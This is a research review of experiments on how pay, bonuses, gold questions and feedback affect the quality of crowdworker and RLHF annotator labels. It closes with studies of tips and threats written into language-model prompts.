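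The third proofreading experiment varied the size of the bonus. Workers could earn an extra 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 for finding 75% of the typos that others found, and a control group had no bonus. The 5-cent bonus made little or no difference. The larger bonuses improved the work, but going from 50 cents to $1 added less than going from 5 cents to 50. Across all 451 workers, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with finding 1.4 more typos (p = 0.002).

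### How the results fit together

This pattern accounts for much of the disagreement about bonuses.

| Experiment | Base pay | Bonus for quality | Group with no bonus? | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | 30 cents | 3 cents | Yes | Little |
| Yin and colleagues, steady bonus | 1 cent | 4 to 32 cents | No | No difference between sizes |
| Ho and colleagues, proofreading | 50 cents | 5 cents | Yes | Little or none |
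| Ho and colleagues, proofreading | 50 cents | 50 cents or $1 | Yes | Better work |

The 3 cents in Shaw and colleagues' experiment may have been too little to be worth extra effort. Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was already four times the base payment, and Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have been enough to make people try as hard as they could. Yin and colleagues' experiment had no group without a bonus, so it could not show whether bonuses helped at all.

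That explanation of Yin and colleagues' result is probably incomplete. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved their clicking more than those who stayed at 4 cents, so a steady 4 cents had not brought out everyone's best effort. Anchoring fits this better, because people who have only ever seen one bonus may have little sense of whether it is generous. Anchoring less clearly explains why bonus size still mattered in the proofreading task, where each worker also saw only one bonus. Perhaps those workers compared the bonus with their base payment of 50 cents, which would make 5 cents look small but not a dollar.

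Workers' beliefs about rejection help explain the results for flat pay. Ho and colleagues point out that Mason and Watts gave workers extra instructions or tutorials, which may have shown them what work was acceptable. A higher rate would then give workers no reason to exceed that standard. Rogstadius's and Buhrmester's tasks may have been easy enough to do well even at low pay. In the proofreading task, workers did not know how many typos they had to find, so they had more reason to work carefully to avoid losing a larger payment.

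Gratitude was another possible explanation, because workers in the first experiment learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the task. Gilchrist and colleagues had found that workers on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs, did better work if they were hired at $3 an hour and then given a surprise raise to $4 than if they were offered $3 or $4 from the start.

To test this, Ho and colleagues used a new task in which workers looked at 20 pairs of images, half of them identical, and decided whether the images in each pair matched. They first paid people 5 cents to join a contact list, then randomly chose 800 of them and invited 200 to each of four versions of the task. One version paid 50 cents, another paid $1.50, a third paid 50 cents and then a surprise $1, and the last paid 50 cents plus $1 for getting 80% of the pairs right.

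Workers offered $1.50 from the start gave significantly more correct answers than those on 50 cents, and so did those who got the surprise dollar. These two higher-paid groups did not differ significantly, which counts against gratitude as the main explanation, at least for tasks lasting about nine minutes. Workers with the performance bonus did better than all other groups (p < 0.005). This is stronger evidence for performance-based pay than the first proofreading experiment provided, because the bonus did better than the same dollar paid unconditionally.

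### Tasks on which trying harder helps

The same $1 bonus did not improve performance on two other tasks. In one, 220 workers transcribed two images of handwriting. Some could earn the bonus by getting 90% of the words right in one of the images, without knowing which one would count. Workers who weren't offered the bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement and meant the typical worker would have passed anyway. On the harder image, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it (p = 0.055, again one-sided).

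The other task left more room to improve. Four hundred workers transcribed ten short audio clips of people with strong accents, and those without a bonus got 75.4% of the words right. Ho and colleagues tried pass marks of 80%, 85% and 90% for the bonus, but none made a significant difference. They then checked whether the bonus had helped with individual words. Out of 97 words, workers with the 85% pass mark did better than the control group on 52 and worse on 44, close to what chance would produce. If a listener can't make out a word in an unfamiliar accent, playing the clip again may not help.

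Ho and colleagues conclude that performance-based pay works on effort-responsive tasks, and they propose a simple way to identify such tasks. Before offering a bonus, an employer runs a small pilot at flat pay, records how long each worker takes, and plots time against quality. A bonus may be worthwhile if slower workers do clearly better, but probably isn't if time and quality are unrelated.

This test would have given the right answer for all four of their tasks. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found and 0.17 more image pairs judged correctly, and both relationships were very unlikely to be due to chance. Time had no significant relationship with accuracy in either transcription task.

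However, the test relies on a correlation between time and quality, and something else may cause both. Suppose half the workers in a pilot are experienced editors who take ten minutes and find 16 typos, while the rest take five minutes and find 10. The plot would show more than one extra typo found per extra minute. But if the editors find more because they are better at spelling, paying the others to spend another five minutes might help very little. The test can also miss cases where a bonus would help. If skilled workers finish early with good results, the plot may not show that each person would do better by slowing down.

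Spending more time on a task does not always improve the answers, as with the base-rate problems in Nairobi. Time spent is also a rough measure of effort on a platform, because someone may leave a task open while doing something else.

Another difficulty is that an employer would need almost 200 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.2. With that many workers, it would be more informative to offer the bonus to a random half and compare the results. This directly tests whether the bonus works, although it costs more and might still miss a small improvement. Ho and colleagues had about 167 workers in each group of their first experiment, and their results were borderline. The plot of time against quality is most useful as a cheap way to choose which tasks to test in a proper experiment.

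### Relevance judgements and agreement between workers

Judging whether a document is relevant to a search is closer to what raters do than looking for typos is, because it requires some interpretation and trained assessors often disagree. In *An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments*, Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling measured workers' accuracy and their agreement with each other at two levels of flat pay. Mechanical Turk workers read pages from old books and decided whether each was relevant to a topic, such as the sinking of the Titanic. Trusted judges had already labelled all 800 pages.

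Each task paid either 10 or 25 cents and contained either five or ten pages. Some tasks were open to anyone, and others only to workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Three workers judged every page under each of the eight combinations of pay, length and eligibility. The researchers rejected work that was both very fast and missing most answers to a simple check, which asked for the last word on each page. The table shows the results for the work they accepted. Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, corrects for chance agreement, but works for more than two raters.

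| Who could take the task | Pages | Accuracy at 10 cents | Accuracy at 25 cents | Kappa at 10 cents | Kappa at 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 5 | 62% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Anyone | 10 | 59% | 64% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Workers with a good record | 5 | 63% | 71% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Workers with a good record | 10 | 60% | 70% | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Workers with a good record were 8 to 10 points more accurate at the higher payment, and their kappa was nearly twice as high. Results were mixed when anyone could take the task. Accuracy and kappa were poor throughout. About 60% of the pages were irrelevant, so a worker who always answered "not relevant" would have been roughly as accurate as the workers paid 10 cents.

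The difference in unusable work was even larger. Kazai and colleagues rejected 33% of submissions at 10 cents (708 of 2,148) and 14% at 25 cents (235 of 1,675). They didn't pay for rejected work, but somebody still had to detect it and repost the tasks.

The higher rate produced better labels, but a fixed budget buys fewer of them. In the five-page tasks for workers with a good record, each label cost 2 cents at the lower rate and 5 cents at the higher one, so seven labels at the lower rate cost about as much as three at the higher rate (14 and 15 cents). If workers' errors were independent, the majority of the three would be right about 80% of the time, compared with about 77% for the majority of the seven. The higher rate is slightly better value on these figures, and its advantage would grow if workers shared misunderstandings that extra labels could not correct.

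The experiment can't show that pay caused these differences. Workers chose which tasks to accept after seeing the pay, and the same person could work at both rates. The 25-cent tasks may have attracted better workers, or the same workers may have been more careful.

*Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) compared paid and unpaid raters. Five medical students were paid €20 an hour to judge whether web pages were relevant to health searches. Other medical students then judged many of the same pages without pay, as a class exercise. The researchers used each group's judgements to rank 42 sets of results from competing search systems. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

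Swapping one paid student's judgements for another's barely changed the rankings, with a tau of at least 0.90. Replacing the paid judgements with unpaid ones gave a tau of 0.81 on one measure of search quality, 0.68 on another and 0.64 on a third. Random labels gave 0.60 on the third measure, so the unpaid judgements were hardly better than chance at reproducing the original ranking there.

Pay may have had little to do with this. The unpaid students had no training and strict time limits, and they tended to judge whether a page matched the search words instead of whether it would help diagnose the patient's condition. Palotti and colleagues suspect the lack of training was the cause. The study shows that two groups of raters can apply different standards to the same instructions and reach different conclusions about which system is best. Higher pay would not fix that unless it led raters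 to learn the intended standard.

### Fair pay and raises

Workers may also respond to whether a payment seems fair. According to equity theory in social psychology, people try to match their effort to what they receive. *When Does More Money Work?* (Ye, You and Robert, 2017) tested this with 152 workers, who received a flat payment of either 40 cents or $1 for about eight minutes' work. That is $3 or $7.50 an hour, and workers on the platform typically considered $6 fair. One task was to click a moving button as often as possible in two minutes. The other tested whether workers had read an instruction hidden in a paragraph of text.

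Workers paid $1 rated their pay as fairer (3.59 out of 5, compared with 2.92) and were more satisfied, but they didn't do better work. Pay had a correlation of −0.05 with clicks and −0.06 with following the instruction, and both could easily be due to chance.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless conclude that higher pay improved clicking by making workers feel fairly treated. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. This method can find an indirect effect even when there is no overall effect, if something else cancels it out. That may have happened here, but the evidence is weak. The researchers randomised pay but not feelings of fairness, which they measured after the tasks, so workers who felt fairly paid may have differed in other ways. The overall effect, which matters more to an employer, was close to zero.

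In a longer study, Auer and colleagues recruited 359 people for a half-hour questionnaire that paid 50 cents, $1 or $2, and invited them to repeat it about six weeks later for the same amount, twice as much or four times as much. Workers learned both amounts before they accepted. Pay most clearly affected how many came back.

| First payment | Returned for the same pay | Returned for double | Returned for four times as much |
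|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| $1 | 35% | 38% | 55% |
| $2 | 45% | 43% | 70% |

Pay had no significant effect on workers' performance on attention checks, questions with an obvious required answer. Workers passed an average of 4.5 out of 5 in the first round, so there was little room for improvement. Higher pay also did not consistently reduce how often workers gave the same response to many questions in a row, another sign of carelessness. Auer and colleagues conclude that pay did not substantially affect data quality.

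One of their results makes that conclusion less certain. Because people answered the same questions twice, the researchers could measure each person's consistency. People who were paid more the first time answered the personality questions more consistently (p < 0.001). Among those who got no raise, the average correlation between a person's two sets of answers was 0.48 in the 50-cent group and 0.78 in the $2 group. However, only seven people in the 50-cent group and 18 in the $2 group came back, so these averages are very imprecise. The returning workers in the two groups may also have differed in ways other than pay.

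If raters improve with practice, higher pay could help a long rating project by keeping experienced raters, even if it doesn't make anyone try harder. Auer and colleagues did not test this, since both rounds used the same questionnaire. They argue that fair pay is an ethical obligation in any case, because workers have little power to negotiate. Workers in their own lowest-paid group earned an average of $1.11 an hour. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) describe several models of fair pay for crowdworkers, including one that pays better workers more because they deserve it. A flat rate remains the most common model in research, mainly because it is convenient.

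### Who accepts the task

If an employer posts two identical tasks at different rates, most workers will choose the better-paid one. The workers on each task may therefore differ in experience, speed or how much they need the money, so researchers can't tell whether the pay or the people caused any difference in quality. The studies handled this problem in different ways.

| Study | How workers came to be on a particular rate | Could pay affect who took part? |
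|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Random assignment on arrival, with each bonus explained just before its task | Hardly |
| Ho and colleagues, proofreading and transcription | Random assignment after accepting the task | Hardly |
| Ho and colleagues, image pairs | Random assignment before a private invitation that stated the pay | Yes, because people could decline |
| Ye and colleagues | One rate posted at a time, always on weekday mornings | Yes |
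| Auer and colleagues | One combination posted at a time, over four months | Yes |
| Kazai and colleagues | Workers chose between posted tasks | Yes |
| Palotti and colleagues | Separate groups of paid and unpaid students | Yes |

Assigning bonuses at random after workers accept a task gives the cleanest measure of effort. Even then, some workers may quit when they learn that they have no bonus. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in how many workers finished in each group. The numbers were also similar for the image task, where people knew their pay before deciding whether to take part. These similar numbers make a large difference in who took part seem less likely, though they don't rule it out.

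Posting one rate at a time prevents workers from comparing offers, but it doesn't make the groups who accept each rate equivalent. A worker who ignores a 40-cent task on Monday may accept a $1 task on Tuesday. Auer and colleagues also spread their different offers from January to May, so the available workers may have changed for reasons unrelated to pay.

Higher pay can attract skilled people who would ignore a lower offer, but it can also attract people who want to collect as many payments as possible with little effort. This is consistent with Kazai and colleagues' results, in which the higher rate was associated with clearly better labels only when workers needed a good record to take the task. Other explanations are possible, but an employer who raises pay without screening applicants may be paying more for the same careless work.

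Attracting better people complicates an experiment but benefits an employer. Employers may get this benefit if they advertise the higher rate, because that can change who applies. Giving the higher rate to existing raters can only change how hard they work and how long they stay. The proofreading experiments are a better guide to the effect of offering existing raters a bonus, because those workers learned about the extra money after they had accepted the job.

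## Studies of people who rate or label for AI systems

Unlike the proofreading experiments, comparisons of chatbot answers often have no answer key, so employers tend to use their own judgement instead. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. In a job like that, a bonus for accuracy partly rewards raters for sharing their employer's views.

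Existing datasets provide little evidence about the effect of pay, because few of their creators reported what they paid labellers. *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited* (2021) examined 45 machine-learning papers that used newly collected human labels. Thirty-one gave no information about pay, ten rewarded labellers with authorship, and four used volunteers. The best evidence therefore comes from a few experiments, most of which varied the rule for earning a bonus rather than its size.

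### A bonus compared with clearer instructions

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested pay and instructions together. They randomly gave 307 annotators clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard for labelling images. The distinction between rules and standards comes from law. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, while "do not drive at excessive speed" is a standard, which leaves the driver to decide what counts as excessive. Everyone earned £4.50, and some annotators in each group could earn another £3 for accuracy.

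Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with a standard. The bonus raised accuracy by only 3%. The group with both the rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%, but also the slowest, taking 32% longer than the group with a standard and no bonus.

The rules may have improved accuracy more than the bonus did because an annotator who doesn't know whether a photograph of a bleeding footballer counts as "violent" can't find out by trying harder. The bonus could add two-thirds to each annotator's pay, whereas an employer has to write the rules only once. Laux and colleagues found that rules were the cheaper way to improve accuracy, even after allowing for the extra time annotators spent applying them. But they tested only one size of bonus, £3, so £1 might have worked as well and £10 might have worked better.

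### Gold questions in preference comparisons

The experiment closest to the rating work behind RLHF comes from one of the contract theory papers discussed earlier. Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person saw nine prompts, such as a request for help with smuggling weapons, and chose the safer of two answers to each. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

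The researchers compared two kinds of gold question. Forty-five people saw two ordinary pairs that a reward model had picked out as the most clear-cut in the dataset. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence stating that this was an attention check and which answer to select for the bonus. Surveys often use such instructed checks to test whether people read the instruction. Here, the required answer was sometimes the less safe one.

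| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items, passed both | Accuracy on other items, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair chosen by a reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary pairs separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, probably because they looked like the rest of the work. But there were only seven other items, so a gap of 11 points is less than one item per person, and the two gaps differ by less than a third of an item. With 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

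The bonus was the same size for everyone, and no group worked without one. The experiment therefore shows that gold questions can help an employer identify better annotators, but it does not show that the bonus made anyone more accurate.

Using a reward model to find gold questions saves expert time. On most of the six preference datasets that Liu and colleagues tested, the model agreed with the recorded human choice on more than 90% of the pairs it was most certain about. But these pairs are very easy. Models gave the preferred answers to the two gold questions a probability above 99.99%, so even a rater who skims might pass. If the reward model shares a mistake with earlier raters, the method could also mark that mistake as the correct answer, and a larger bonus would then give new raters more reason to repeat it. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the model's candidates before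 anyone uses them.

### Asking the same question twice

Gold questions are harder to find when people reasonably disagree. Suppose 70% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and experts split the same way. A careful annotator and an expert will then agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Someone who clicks at random will agree with the expert 50% of the time, so an employer would need a few hundred checks to tell the careful annotator from the random clicker.

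In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated that, for three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal checker would have to inspect between 100 and 500 items to distinguish careful annotators from less careful ones with reasonable confidence. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of that work. They note that the company might as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

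Their alternative is the repeated-item check described earlier. If someone is careful on a share $\eta$ of items and otherwise guesses, the chance of a match is

$$\frac{1+\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. At $\delta = 0$ they always repeat their first answer, and at $\delta = 1$ their second answer matches the first half the time. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator's answers match 95% of the time and a random clicker's match 50% of the time. That gap is much wider than the one between 58% and 50%, so the employer needs far fewer checks. In the paper's calculations, repeated items usually work better than expert checks on datasets with many close calls.

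However, the employer doesn't know $\delta$. An annotator who matches 86% of the time might be careful on 80% of items, with $\delta$ at 0.1, or might read everything carefully but find more of the pairs hard to decide between, with $\delta$ at 0.28. A bonus for consistency would penalise both annotators equally.

Raters can also repeat their earlier choices without being careful or accurate. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will make the same choice every time, even if the employer swaps the order, and others might remember their first choice and repeat it without rereading the item. Raising a bonus for consistency would make both shortcuts more profitable. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by calculation on existing datasets and did not test how annotators behave when their pay depends on repeating themselves.

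The formula also assumes that careless answers are random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Without correct answers to compare them with, nobody can say which set of verdicts was better. But these results mean that rewarding consistency could change which opinions a model learns, as well as reduce noise.

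### Showing raters their mistakes

Employers can also use gold questions to give feedback, by showing workers the right answer as soon as they submit their own. This is called visible gold. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues compared visible gold with several pay schemes. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who had all qualified for such tasks before, drew boxes around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs contained between 1 and 14 faces, so some took much more work than others.

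The researchers scored each box by dividing its overlap with the correct box by the total area the two covered. A perfect box scored 100 and a missed face scored 0. They kept average pay at about 4 cents per face but varied how workers earned it.

| Scheme | Average score | Average time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cents for 1–7 faces, 44 cents for 8–14 | 73.7 | 183 seconds |
| 4 cents for each face in the photograph, set in advance | 69.1 | 227 seconds |
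| 4 cents guaranteed, with a bonus for further correct faces | 59.5 | 243 seconds |
| Visible gold, with a warning for poor work | 75.5 | 168 seconds |
| Visible gold, with a bonus for good work | 74.7 | 194 seconds |
| Improved visible gold, with bonuses and blocking | 79.3 | 168 seconds |

Both schemes that matched pay to effort produced worse work than the standard rates, contrary to what Hettiachchi and colleagues had expected. The bonus for each correct face produced the worst work, even though workers spent a third longer on each photograph. The researchers think workers did not want to rely on a bonus when the guaranteed pay was so low. If so, moving money from guaranteed pay into a bonus may lead to less careful work, unless workers trust that they will receive the bonus.

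Visible gold questions gave a small improvement, and a bonus for good results and a warning that poor results could exclude workers from future tasks did not differ significantly in effect (p = 0.26). The bonus was 8 or 22 cents per photograph, depending on the number of faces. The improved version gave workers more gold questions at the start and fewer later. It also showed them their current accuracy, paid bonuses at two levels of quality, and blocked anyone who kept failing. Together, these changes raised scores by 5.6 points over the standard scheme, mainly on photographs with many faces, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the other changes.

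Feedback may also have worked partly by changing who did the labelling. Many workers in the visible gold groups left after a few photographs, and the researchers suspect that the checks put some of them off. There were also few workers, only 24 under the standard scheme, and each could label as many photographs as they liked. The significance tests treated each piece of work as independent, so a few unusually good or bad workers could account for a difference of one or two points. The large drop with the bonus for each correct face is harder to explain this way.

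### Checking suggestions from an AI

Many annotators now start from a label that a model suggested. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to each check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether people could earn a performance bonus, whether they had to supply the right figure when they rejected a suggestion, and whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

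The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often people corrected the AI, and the sample was large enough that a substantial benefit would have been hard to miss. People who had to supply the right figure when they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones, presumably because of the extra work. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else, and sceptics caught more errors. For this kind of work, making corrections easier looks like a better first step than adding a bonus.

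Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why people might knowingly accept a suggestion that is worse than their own judgement. Suppose someone earns $w$ for a right answer and loses $l$ for a wrong one, and that working out the answer takes effort worth $e$. To earn the most after allowing for effort, they should accept the AI's answer whenever

$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{person}} - \frac{e}{w+l}$$

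where the two probabilities are the AI's and the person's chances of being right. If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny, it pays to accept suggestions from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate. At 60 pence per right answer, that margin shrinks to less than 2 points. The theory therefore predicts that larger rewards will make people rely less on bad advice.

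The experiment tested a different remedy, paying people for working out the answer themselves. Each of 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence level, and could either accept the suggestion or classify the image themselves. There were three pay rules, and the most anyone could earn under each was £1.80.

| | 6p per right answer | 3p, plus 3p for solving it yourself | 3p, plus 6p for solving it yourself when the AI was unsure |
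|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced the share of suggestions that people accepted. But many people who could earn a bonus on every image chose to solve images themselves and then entered the AI's answers. Some of these matches were honest, since a correct solution matches a correct suggestion. Other participants wrote that they had done this for the money.

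The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report that the targeted bonus significantly improved overall accuracy, by 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, far from significant. They report 5.04, apparently because their weighting treats the data as if it came from thousands of people. Even the gain of more than 7 points on images where people usually beat the AI may be due to chance. The changes in how often people accepted suggestions, or copied them for the bonus, are large enough to remain significant despite this problem.

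Paying people to disagree with an AI, or to appear to have thought independently, is therefore risky. Hiding suggestions until raters have answered, the remedy proposed earlier for anchoring, would also prevent this kind of copying.

Few studies of how people make decisions with AI have tested whether the amount of money matters. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies that used crowdworkers. Base pay appeared in 83 and bonuses in 52, while eight did not mention incentives. Researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb and rarely explained them. In one study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone.

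Only 12 of the 97 discussed how incentives might have affected their results, and only a few of those deliberately varied them. One found that rewards affected overreliance on AI. In another, the amount at stake did not change how much people trusted a model, at least within the limited range tested. Kaur and colleagues point out that these experiments used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But if larger stakes reduce overreliance, experiments that pay a few cents per decision may exaggerate how readily well-paid professionals would accept an AI's mistakes.

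### The missing experiment on annotators' pay

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned preference annotators to different pay rates and then measured their agreement, the accuracy of a reward model trained on their labels, or the behaviour of the final model. In the closest studies, annotators either labelled images or all received the same bonus.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of supporting annotators by training reward models on the labels that each produced. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and information about the task raised the gain to 1.1 points. With search engines and other AI models to help them, it reached 3.2 points. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, and the researchers did not vary their pay. Varying the payment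 instead of the support would provide the missing test of how the size of a payment affects label quality.

A useful version would need at least four groups to separate the effect of the payment's size from the effect of the rule for earning it. The amounts below are examples for a batch of work with 20 hidden gold questions.

| Flat payment | Bonus per correct gold answer | Most a rater can earn |
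|---|---|---|
| $10 | None | $10 |
| $20 | None | $20 |
| $10 | 10 cents | $12 |
| $10 | 50 cents | $20 |

The two bonus groups differ only in the size of the bonus, and the two flat-pay groups differ only in the size of the payment. Comparing $20 flat with $10 plus the larger bonus would show whether it helps to make part of the same total depend on accuracy. As in the proofreading experiments, researchers should assign people to groups after they accept the job and record how many leave.

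All groups should label the same pairs of answers. Some pairs should have a correct choice that experts can establish, such as which of two programs works, and others should depend on taste. Researchers can measure accuracy on the pairs with a correct choice and ask for confidence ratings to check calibration. On matters of taste, they can test whether a larger bonus for matching the employer's gold answers also shifts raters' opinions on items that don't count towards the bonus. Repeating some pairs with the two answers swapped would measure consistency. Agreement between raters would not be enough by itself to show that their labels are reliable. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that tight deadlines can lead people to rely on the same superficial cues and so agree more.

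The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose each rater judges 200 pairs with known answers, and raters' underlying accuracy averages about 75% with a standard deviation of 8 points. Researchers would need about 130 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy between two groups. Four groups would produce just over 100,000 labels on these pairs alone.

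Researchers would then train reward models on each group's labels and test them on pairs that independent experts had judged without knowing about the pay. This step matters because a bonus that only reduces random clicking might improve the labels without improving the model much. Researchers should compare the groups once with equal numbers of labels, to measure quality, and once with equal spending, to measure value for money. They would also need to train several reward models per group. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, models trained on three similar subsets of the data differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotation method changed, more than the 0.4 points gained from the simplest form of human labelling.

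## Experiments that promise AI models a reward in the prompt

Researchers can test how a promised reward affects a model by adding just one sentence to the prompt, and they can change the amount and repeat the test thousands of times, whereas an experiment on annotators' pay needs hundreds of people. Most tests on models measure how well they answer questions, and only a few measure how they rate other models' outputs.

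Promising a reward might improve a language model's answers because the model learns to continue text that people wrote. In that text, an offer of good money often comes before careful work, so a prompt that mentions a tip might make a careful answer more likely. In late 2023, a social media post claimed that offering tips improved answers, and some prompt-writing guides began to recommend it.

There are also reasons to doubt it, since nobody pays the tip and the promise doesn't change the model's parameters. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model always makes its maximum effort because its architecture fixes the computation for each query. That seems too strong, because the architecture largely fixes the computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a model can reason for longer or write a longer answer.

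### Tips from $1 to $1,000

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) describes an early test that is now mainly of historical interest. In December 2023, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 a total of 11,000 items from 11 tasks. Many were labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a comment was toxic or a film review positive. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt that either promised a tip "for a perfect response" or said they would not tip. They counted how many answers differed from those to the original prompt to measure consistency.

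| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B accuracy | Llama 2 70B accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Llama 2 70B answers changed | GPT-3.5 answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% | – | – |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 18.5% | 7.7% |
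| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% | 21.3% | 7.7% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% | 24.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed, although each tip altered more than 7% of its answers. The tips must have corrected about as many errors as they introduced. Adding a space to the end of the prompt changed 4.6% of answers, so a large part of this inconsistency had little to do with money.

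With the largest Llama model, each increase in the tip changed more answers and lowered accuracy. The smallest model scored about 10 points higher with a $1 tip, but its judgement may not have improved. Without a tip, it scored 21% and 33% on two tasks with only two possible answers, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of its answers may therefore have been unusable, and the sentence offering the tip may have led it to give more answers in a valid form. Salinas and Morstatter used only one wording for the tips, so these results may not hold for other wordings.

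### From $1,000 to a trillion dollars

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, August 2025) reports a larger test, on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models answered 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt.

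The study tested a plain prompt and eight variations. In two, the user promised a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. In three, the user threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy if it was wrong. In another, the user said the answer was very important to their career. The last two were longer. One was an email warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials, and the other was an offer of $1 billion to an expert who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment.

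The two tips differed by a factor of a billion, but neither produced a meaningful overall improvement. On GPQA Diamond, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the effects were small. On MMLU-Pro, 10 of 40 were significant. Chance would produce about two significant results in each set, so some of the wording probably mattered, almost entirely for the two Gemini models. The rewards and threats don't explain all of these effects. Both Gemini models did much worse on MMLU-Pro with the shutdown email because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The cancer prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 points, but it also told the model that it was an expert and should do the task fully, so the money may not have caused the improvement.

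Results on individual questions varied far more. Changing the prompt raised accuracy by as much as 36 points on one question and lowered it by as much as 35 on another. Suppose a tip raises accuracy by 30 points on 20 of 200 questions and lowers it by 30 points on another 20. The average stays the same, but anyone who tried only one of the first 20 would conclude that tipping works. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

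Some of the swings may also be due to chance. If a model is right half the time on a question with either of two prompts, and each prompt is tried 25 times, the second prompt will score at least 36 points higher in about one of every 130 comparisons. GPQA Diamond alone had almost 1,600 comparisons per model, though not all were on questions that the model got right about half the time.

A single anecdote is even weaker evidence. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, and someone asks it once without a tip and once with one, there is a one-in-four chance that only the answer with the tip will be right, even if the tip has no effect.

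The same team had found in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025) that the results also depend on how researchers score the trials. If a question counts as solved when most of the answers are right, going from 12 to 13 correct answers out of 25 changes the result from a failure to a success.

### Newer models and other rewards

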